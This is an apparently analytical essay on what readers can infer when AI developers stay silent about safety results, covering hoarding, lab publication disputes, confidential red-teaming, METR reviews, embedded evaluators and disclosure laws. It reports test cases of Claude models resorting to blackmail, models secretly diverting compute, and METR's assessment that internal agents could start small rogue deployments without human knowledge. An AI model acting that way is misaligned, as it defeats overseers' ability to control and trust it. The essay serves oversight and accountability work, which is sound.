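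A law requiring AI developers to publish their safety results could discourage safety research unless it also required them to run safety tests. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the same objection to its own suggestion of mandatory publication. Companies might invest less in safety research, or relabel it as research on improving models. The problem is smaller where a law or a company's own policy specifies which tests the company must run.

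An AI company that avoided a test for this reason would be unlikely to announce it, so outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from one that ran out of time. The sellers in Matthews and Postlewaite's model don't know their product's quality in advance, but a developer's staff may already suspect that a test would go badly. If such suspicions lead companies to skip tests, an untested model is more likely than average to be dangerous, and silence is bad news even when the company has no result to hide. The three-way example assumed a 20% chance of danger when nobody had done a study. If that chance were 30%, silence would raise the reader's overall estimate from 24% to 30%.

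### Safety hoarding

The essay on closed-door research introduced the term "safety hoarding" for when a company, for commercial reasons, delays publishing important safety research. A company may want to be known as the only safe developer, especially among business customers. It may also be preparing for stricter regulation, since private safety methods would let it comply quickly while its competitors were still catching up. Or it might wait until the public cares more about safety, when publishing would do more for its reputation.

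The essay's author is confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and suggests that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished work. The essay calls for a study comparing how often companies have published safety papers and other papers over the years, which would be much better evidence than a few conversations with staff.

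A reader of the essay objected, with good reason, that companies gain little by hoarding research on catastrophic risk. Customers might pay for a model that doesn't make embarrassing mistakes, but they have little reason to pay one particular supplier to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because the harm would fall on everybody, whichever supplier they had chosen. The author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks is a nuisance that customers want to avoid, and it may also be an early sign of serious danger. The reader agreed with that example. Hoarding is therefore most plausible for research that solves everyday problems and also bears on catastrophic ones.

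Better evidence of hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. According to the essay, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry for a study published in April 2025 and asked why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an advantage. One called data "the new gold", because whoever developed solutions first would reach the market first. Interviewees also worried that revealing how they collected and labeled data would show how their software worked. They recognized that not sharing data was wasteful, and one remarked on how many cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

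The parallel with AI is useful but imperfect. Carmakers can't sell a driverless car until they have shown that it is safe, so safety knowledge is almost the product itself. Developers of language models can release a product without that proof, so they have less to gain by keeping safety knowledge to themselves and face less pressure to produce it.

### Conflicting accounts from OpenAI

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen recalled in a July 2025 essay about his time there that most of it stays private. He was arguing that OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics thought, so he had little reason to exaggerate its secrecy. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, notes that French-Owen had spent just over a year there. The company was growing so fast that he had been there longer than about 70% of its staff,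 so he had seen a good deal of its recent culture, though not much of its history.

Asked about French-Owen's remark, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published". "X-risk", or existential risk, means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Gao added that the unpublished work was mostly about practical risks, and that OpenAI did little existential-risk research. Steven Adler, who had left the company, answered that he had met pushback on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

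These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because French-Owen was describing all safety work, most of which he thought was about practical risks, while Gao was describing a small part of it. French-Owen counted bioweapons among the practical risks, so Gao's answer may not cover the tests that matter most to someone worried about a biological attack. On existential risk, Gao later acknowledged that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives and that his experience might not be typical. Based on what trusted colleagues had told him, he thought the company had probably blocked some people from publishing.

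Two other former employees, both anonymous, gave the essay's author similarly mixed accounts. One, a policy researcher, said that getting approval had become harder over the years, particularly for work that described a problem without offering a solution. The other said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work on controlling very advanced AI and later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. A comment on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* pointed out that some former staff may have stayed silent because they had signed agreements not to criticize the company.

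A dispute over economic research is clearer evidence that OpenAI's decisions about what to publish can depend on results. In a WIRED report quoted by beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economics team's scope. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that there was a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

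This research was about jobs and the economy, so it doesn't show that OpenAI hides alarming safety tests. But it makes that somewhat more believable, because the company would face similar pressure over a damaging safety result. The policy researcher's account also makes it more believable.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The most detailed account of a publication policy is an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on research papers. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main changes: DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper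 was worth publishing.

An embargo on every strategic paper delays good and bad results alike, so a reader can infer less from failing to find a recent study, at least for the first six months. Companies now replace their models so quickly that a paper delayed by six months may describe a system that fewer people still use.

The newspaper's sources also described publication decisions that did depend on results. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If they are right, DeepMind's silence is somewhat bad news about its own models. It also shouldn't reassure outsiders about competitors' models, even though DeepMind has the expertise to find their flaws.

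Many outlets repeated this story, but they all relied on the same seven interviews, so their articles count as one piece of evidence about DeepMind's secrecy. That evidence is fairly good, because the newspaper spoke to several people and they described specific rules. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. The story was about research in general and did not report how many safety papers the rules had stopped.

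Secrecy may also make it harder for a company to hire and keep researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of technical staff. In the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it was hiring only about two. Zeki's founder said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, which the firm's researchers think may have made DeepMind less attractive. Nolan's interviews with five current and former employees suggested other causes, including higher pay elsewhere, poor morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. The hiring data can't separate these causes, so the data are weak evidence about the effect of the rules. But if researchers do prefer employers that let them publish,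 a company that competes for them has a reason to limit its secrecy.

The essay on closed-door research bases its account of Anthropic on two unnamed researchers. In late 2023, one said the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, the other said researchers were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Both appear to have worked at Anthropic when they spoke, so they had some reason to present it favorably, and only one of the accounts is fairly recent. Still, both accounts suggest that the main obstacle to publishing there is the effort it takes. If that is accurate, readers should worry less when Anthropic leaves a minor project unpublished than they would if it were withholding the work to protect its image.

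Openness has also brought Anthropic bad press. It published tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail, and one reader complained that news articles had then vilified Claude. Coverage like that makes alarming findings riskier to publish than reassuring ones, both for Anthropic and for any competitor that sees it.

### What a count of papers leaves out

Companies do publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. The companies contributed to 383 of these, about 15% of their papers, and the universities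 to 795, about 12% of theirs.

These figures show that leading developers publish some of their safety work, but the 383 papers could be most of it or a small fraction. Strauss and colleagues used a model to judge each paper's subject, and it may have misjudged some. They also didn't collect papers from Meta's website by hand, so the company total is probably somewhat low.

The count is more useful for comparing subjects. The companies increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives explain much of this gap, since companies could lose customers or face lawsuits over problems with products already in use. But universities,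 which face little of that risk, devoted only a slightly larger share of their papers to these subjects. This is probably partly because outsiders can't get the necessary data, a problem Strauss and colleagues also emphasize.

Indexes that grade companies partly on openness, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, have a similar limit. Their graders can't count studies that nobody outside the company knows about. A poor grade is a reason to assume that a company is unlikely to publish any given study, but it doesn't show whether the company is less likely to publish bad results than good ones.

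### How the frictions change the worked example

In the original three-way example, the developer had a 70% chance of publishing a reassuring study, which is optimistic for a company whose staff say most safety work stays private. The result below uses 30% instead and keeps the chance of publishing an alarming study at 20%.

| Situation | Belief before | Chance of silence | Product | Belief after silence |
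|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring study | 40% | 70% | 0.28 | about 33% |
| Alarming study | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | about 19% |
| No study | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | about 48% |

The reader's belief that research exists now falls from 60% to 52%, rather than to 41% as before. The chance that any existing study was alarming rises from 33% to 36%, rather than to 57%. The probability that an alarming study exists falls slightly, from 20% to 19%, because the developer is now nearly as likely to publish an alarming study as a reassuring one.

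An obstacle such as lack of time would make companies less likely to publish both reassuring and alarming studies, while fear of bad publicity would mainly make them less likely to publish alarming ones. The next table compares these cases, using the same chances of danger as before: 5% after a reassuring study, 50% after an alarming one and 20% with no study.

| Why the developer publishes less | Chance of publishing a reassuring study | Chance of publishing an alarming study | Belief that research exists, after silence | Chance that an existing study was alarming | Chance that the model is dangerous |
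|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 20% | 41% | 57% | 24% |
| It protects successful methods | 30% | 20% | 52% | 36% | 21% |
| It lacks time for any write-up | 30% | 9% | 54% | 39% | 21% |
| It fears bad publicity | 70% | 0% | 44% | 63% | 26% |

In this example, how reliably the company publishes good news matters more than whether it would hide bad news, though people who suspect a cover-up tend to concentrate on the latter. Assuming that the company hides every alarming study raises the estimated chance of danger by only two percentage points over the original example. Lowering the rate at which it publishes good news to 30% removes most of the reason for concern about its silence.

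The staff accounts are too few and vague to give an exact figure for any company, but they suggest that the figure varies with the kind of work. A leading developer that usually reports a standard biology benchmark would probably publish a good score on it, so 70% may be too low. 30% may be too high for an internal research project at OpenAI or a paper under embargo at Google DeepMind.

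## Confidential red-teaming, redactions and reports to regulators

A company can read the results of a research project before deciding whether to publish them. But a company and its red-teamers often agree on secrecy before testing begins, so good results stay private along with bad ones. Outsiders can therefore infer much less about the results from secrecy agreed in advance than from a company's later decision not to publish.

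### Why the results stay secret whatever they show

The records of a red-teaming exercise on biological weapons include the questions, the model's answers and an expert's notes on which answers were right. Publishing the notes could help an attacker even if the model did badly, because the expert's corrections would supply the right answers. Publishing failed attacks on a model's safeguards can be hazardous too, since they may work on a competitor's model.

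People who test what AI models know about nuclear weapons have little legal choice about whether to publish their detailed results. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside the government. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. The detailed results are not public. Outsiders can't infer from their absence how much the models know, because the results would be missing whether the models answered every question correctly or none.

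Contracts have a similar effect on less dangerous material. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator may not publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Evaluators also have their own rules. Apollo Research marks every new project Secret by default, and staff have to justify lowering the level.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, has published an outline of its confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know whose it is, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff against even confirming that it lacks access to something, because that "reveals information by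 exclusion". It also discourages them from saying informally that no company has a model close to some level of ability. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a METR employee's refusal to discuss a model whether METR tested it or what it found.

### What silence means under each arrangement

If readers hear nothing about a test that a developer might have run, what they should conclude depends on who was allowed to publish the result.

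| Arrangement | What the public normally gets | What hearing nothing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Methods and results, good or bad | Probably nobody ran the test, or somebody broke the arrangement |
| Publication with redactions | Conclusions, with some of the evidence removed | The same about the conclusions, but little about the missing details |
| Report to a regulator only | Nothing directly | Very little, unless the regulator would have acted openly on a bad result |
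| Private report to the company | Whatever the company releases | Bad news if the company was free to release a good result, otherwise very little |
| Classified testing | At most, a statement that testing took place | Very little |

A private report to the company is the easiest to misread, because the tester and the company may have different rights to disclose the findings. If the contract silences the tester but lets the company quote favorable findings, outsiders can infer nothing from the tester's silence, but the company's silence is evidence that the findings were unfavorable. In the earlier example, a company's silence about a finished test multiplied the odds of an alarming result by 2.7. If the contract restricts both sides equally, the multiplier is close to 1.

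Government testers have often reported their findings privately. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models before and after release. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. A reader who saw no warning from either institute couldn't conclude that a model had passed, because any warning might have gone only to the company.

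When no test results are published, readers can't assume that a confidential test took place. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The article relies on people who spoke to the Financial Times. If they hadn't spoken, it would have been hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had refused the test or the test had been done confidentially.

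A private report can still make the public safer, since the company may fix the problem or the government may act on it. Claims Journal (2026) suggested that CAISI's wider testing of models could lead to new enforcement of existing laws. But people who never see the report can't count on the company or the government to act.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed public example so far of a report built on confidential evidence. It assesses the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

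Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI development was moving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, which METR then wrote. The companies had no right to approve the public report's text, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

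METR assessed whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially in the following months.

Four competing companies cooperated with a process that made this partly alarming conclusion public, so the process evidently did not filter out all bad news. It may still have filtered out some because, as METR explains, any company could leave silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its information. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out after seeing its private report. A developer missing from the list may have left, refused or never been asked,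 so its absence is weak evidence about its models. If the companies with the worst results were most likely to leave, an assessment of those that stayed would make the industry look safer than it is.

METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted further information that was important to METR's conclusions. METR acknowledges that deciding what was important was a subjective judgment, and that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims without the report noting each removal. A reader can infer that METR thought its conclusions would hold under full disclosure, but the missing details might still have changed how worried a particular reader felt.

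METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the inputs to its findings on what agents could do and whether they would attempt harm. For example, METR was not aware of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR had a much fuller view of incidents than an ordinary reader, because the companies had privately reported incidents to it. The absence of such cases from METR's knowledge is therefore better evidence that none occurred than their absence from the news, though it still depends on the companies having noticed and reported them.

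### Reviewing a company's own report

METR also reviews developers' own risk reports, which lets readers compare the company's account with that of someone who saw more of the evidence than they can. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the worry is that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own improvement beyond human control.

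METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up and, most importantly, a survey of 16 employees. METR saw the survey questions and some of the other material. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the public report.

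The survey was weak support for a claim of very low risk. The question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most skeptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. METR thought that following up only with those whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, although it had no reason to expect that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

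Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the company's correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which meant Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review. Anthropic had already disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, but an outsider could hardly have discovered that an answer was missing.

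In its May summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests, and by the lack of credible public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research after months on the market. The lack of reports is good evidence here because thousands of outsiders were using the model and many would have been eager to announce such a result. The same argument wouldn't work for a model that only the company's employees could use.

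In March, METR reviewed a different Anthropic report, on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or act against its developers, and used the same kind of evidence. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also thought there might be undetected misbehavior similar to some minor cases that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

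### What an attestation is worth

An attestation is a statement by an outside reviewer who has seen withheld material about whether it changes the public conclusions. METR gave a detailed one in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to comment on the redactions in an earlier report on sabotage. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers compared the redacted and unredacted versions and considered four things:

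- the scope of the redactions
- whether the company's stated reasons justified them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data. The only ones that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computing power Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the exact figures but recommended a public summary. Anthropic added some information to the report.

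How far such a statement should reassure a reader depends on how often the reviewer would have objected if the withheld material had mattered:

chance of an objection = chance of seeing the material × chance of objecting after seeing it

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has withheld something that would change the conclusions, and that the reviewer always signs if it hasn't. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding such an omission and a 90% chance of objecting after finding it, the reviewer would object to 81% of such omissions. A signed attestation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.19 and lowers the reader's 20% estimate to about 5%. If both chances are 60%, the reviewer would object to only 36% of such omissions, the likelihood ratio is 0.64, and the estimate falls to about 14%.

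Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time. In 2025 METR saw a good deal of Anthropic's material, including an unredacted draft of the company's internal review of the report, but it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. METR was allowed to interview employees separately to check the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That employee's account was largely consistent with what Anthropic had said.

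A reviewer who chooses the questions can find things a company didn't mean to hide. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's answers remain private, so readers have METR's word that the company completed the checklist but can't examine what it said.

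Reviewers may also hesitate to object if they need the company's permission to do the next review. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it free access to their models. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the silent exit option and its relatively high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its critical review of Anthropic's survey shows that it does object in public. But it is probably somewhat less likely to object than a reviewer with a legal right of access.

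The reviewer must also be free to tell the public about a refusal. METR reviewed the section on automated research under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which limited the veto's usefulness, because outsiders can notice that a review is missing only if they know it was started.

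Regular reviews have a similar advantage. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If METR reviews every such report for a few years and then skips one, readers will have good reason to ask why.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise. Later that month the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

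The negotiations that followed were mostly about who could publish what. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publications, because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or pass them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

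Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

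Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in that tier. If its review never appeared, readers could not rule out that Anthropic had blocked it, which would be harder for the company to do with a review by METR.

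The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but readers have more reason to discount a favorable attestation from it than from METR.

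OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Critics thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded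 evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the program fell short of Altman's commitment.

An attestation can cover only what the assessor examined. Transluce, for example, will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to look for behavior such as deception and manipulation. If it finds nothing wrong with them, that won't show whether OpenAI's tests for biological weapons are sound. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in advance what Transluce plans to examine, what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under. The pilot lasts six weeks, so outsiders also know roughly when to expect results.

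### What the law makes public

Companies can change the terms of a voluntary arrangement or end it. Laws are harder to escape, but under them companies publish some findings and report others only to officials.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large developers of the most advanced models, who must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security or public safety, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

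Other findings go only to the state. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, the same risk that METR's Frontier Risk Report covers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual report that includes anonymized information about incidents.

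New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that stayed silent in late 2026 couldn't yet be breaching the act's main duties. The amended act's publication requirements closely follow California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, including by red-teaming, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they need to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European public may therefore see much less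 than the regulator does. The regulator may also be relying on limited outside checks, because the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Readers can check whether Illinois's SB 315 also separates findings that developers must publish from those they must report only to the state. The difference affects what outsiders can infer from a developer's silence about a finding.

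California's law requires developers to describe how they will assess catastrophic risk and then to do what they described, but it doesn't set a fixed list of tests. The watchdog that accused OpenAI of leaving out promised risk assessments was relying on this kind of commitment. A missing assessment is a possible breach of the law if the developer promised it, but may only be a gap in the developer's framework if it didn't.

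### A duty to publish and a duty to report

The original three-way example shows how much the choice of duty matters. Its developer had no legal duty, and would publish 70% of reassuring studies and 20% of alarming ones. Suppose a duty to publish, which some developers break, raises these figures to 95% and 90%, and everything else stays the same.

| Legal duty | Belief that research exists, after silence | Belief that an alarming study exists | Chance that the model is dangerous |
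|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% | 24% |
| Report privately to a regulator | 41% | 24% | 24% |
| Report privately, and the regulator acts openly on 30% of alarming studies | 37% | 18% | 22% |
| Publish | 9% | 5% | 21% |

The duty to report privately changes nothing in the second row, because the public hears the same thing either way. The regulator knows more and may reduce the danger, but a reader who can't observe that has no new evidence. The third row covers the case where the regulator sometimes acts visibly, such as by suing the developer or ordering it to withdraw a model, whether or not the developer has published. If the reader sees no such action, that is mildly reassuring.

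If a developer has a duty to publish its safety studies but publishes nothing, that is strong evidence that it did no study. The reader no longer has much reason to suspect a hidden result, but their estimate of the probability of danger barely changes, at 21%, because nobody has tested for it. The economics of testing suggests that such a duty may even encourage a developer not to test.

If developers had to test as well as publish, silence would be rarer and more serious. Suppose this duty reduced the chance of no study to 5%, with reassuring studies still twice as likely as alarming ones. The chance of silence would then be about 11%, and any silence would mean the developer had broken the law.

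### Whistleblowers

These figures depend on developers obeying the rules, and outsiders often can't find out about a hidden study unless an employee reports it. California's law protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. New York's RAISE Act contains no such protection, so employees there rely on the state's general labor law.

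The California provision mostly protects employees who report to officials. An employee who goes straight to a newspaper or an outside evaluator can't rely on it in the same way. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI rules since August 2026, goes further. It can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

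A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why contact with evaluators matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

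The public evidence doesn't settle who was right about the dismissals. But if employees believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired, evaluators will hear less, whatever their contracts allow. In the attestation example, suppose the reviewer still objects 90% of the time after seeing the withheld material, but the chance that the reviewer sees it falls from 90% to 50% because employees stop volunteering information. A signed attestation would then lower a reader's suspicion from 20% to about 12%, instead of to 5%.

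## What came out when earlier silences ended

Some past silences have ended, so we can check what they hid and whether outsiders could have worked it out at the time. A young Soviet physicist correctly inferred one scientific secret from missing papers, but silence gave nobody any reason to suspect another.

### Flyorov and the missing physics papers

In early 1939 physicists around the world learned that the nucleus of a uranium atom can split and release energy, and at first they discussed it openly. Dyakov (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of one Leningrad institute's part in the Soviet bomb project, writes that Soviet physicists learned of the discovery from foreign journals. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, soon published a review citing nearly all the main work by the leading nuclear physicists. Open papers on uranium stopped appearing in the middle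 of 1940.

Georgy Flyorov had studied fission at the same institute and was now a lieutenant in the air force. He thought the Soviet Union should restart its nuclear research, which had stopped after the German invasion, but he couldn't persuade his colleagues or government officials. According to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, he became more determined when he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

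To make this inference, he had to know roughly how many papers to expect and doubt that they had stopped for a harmless reason. The obvious harmless reason was war work. Soviet nuclear physics had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to war work, so an American who inferred a Soviet bomb project from a gap in Soviet journals would have been wrong. But the Western papers had disappeared about a year and a half before the United States entered the war, so war work was a weaker explanation for the gap in American journals.

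Suppose a reader would normally expect to see λ papers over some period, and that papers appear independently at a steady rate. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−λ). Let b be the chance that something harmless would stop all the papers, and assume that a secret project certainly would. For the claim that there is a secret project, seeing no papers has a likelihood ratio of

1 / [b + (1 − b) × e^(−λ)]

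With b at 10%, a reader who begins with a 20% belief in a secret project would end up here:

| Papers the reader expected | Likelihood ratio of seeing none | Belief in a secret project afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 70% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 71% |

Going from five missing papers to twenty makes almost no difference, because by then nearly all of the reader's remaining doubt is about harmless explanations. Ruling out some of those explanations makes much more difference. If b were 2% instead of 10%, the reader in the last row would reach 93%.

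Flyorov couldn't tell from the missing papers whether a bomb would work, but a committee of British physicists had reported in July 1941 that one was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that a Soviet spy got this report to Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov's letter, and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, seems to have suspected that the British had planted the information. Flyorov's evidence was much harder to fake, because the Americans would have had to stop their own physicists from publishing.

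There is little evidence that Flyorov's letter started the Soviet project, though popular accounts sometimes credit it with doing so. Stalin ordered the work in September 1942, and Holloway mentions another prompt, information about German research that had reached Stalin separately. One of Flyorov's letters reached Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the wartime government, but Dyakov notes that nobody knows what became of the originals.

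### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

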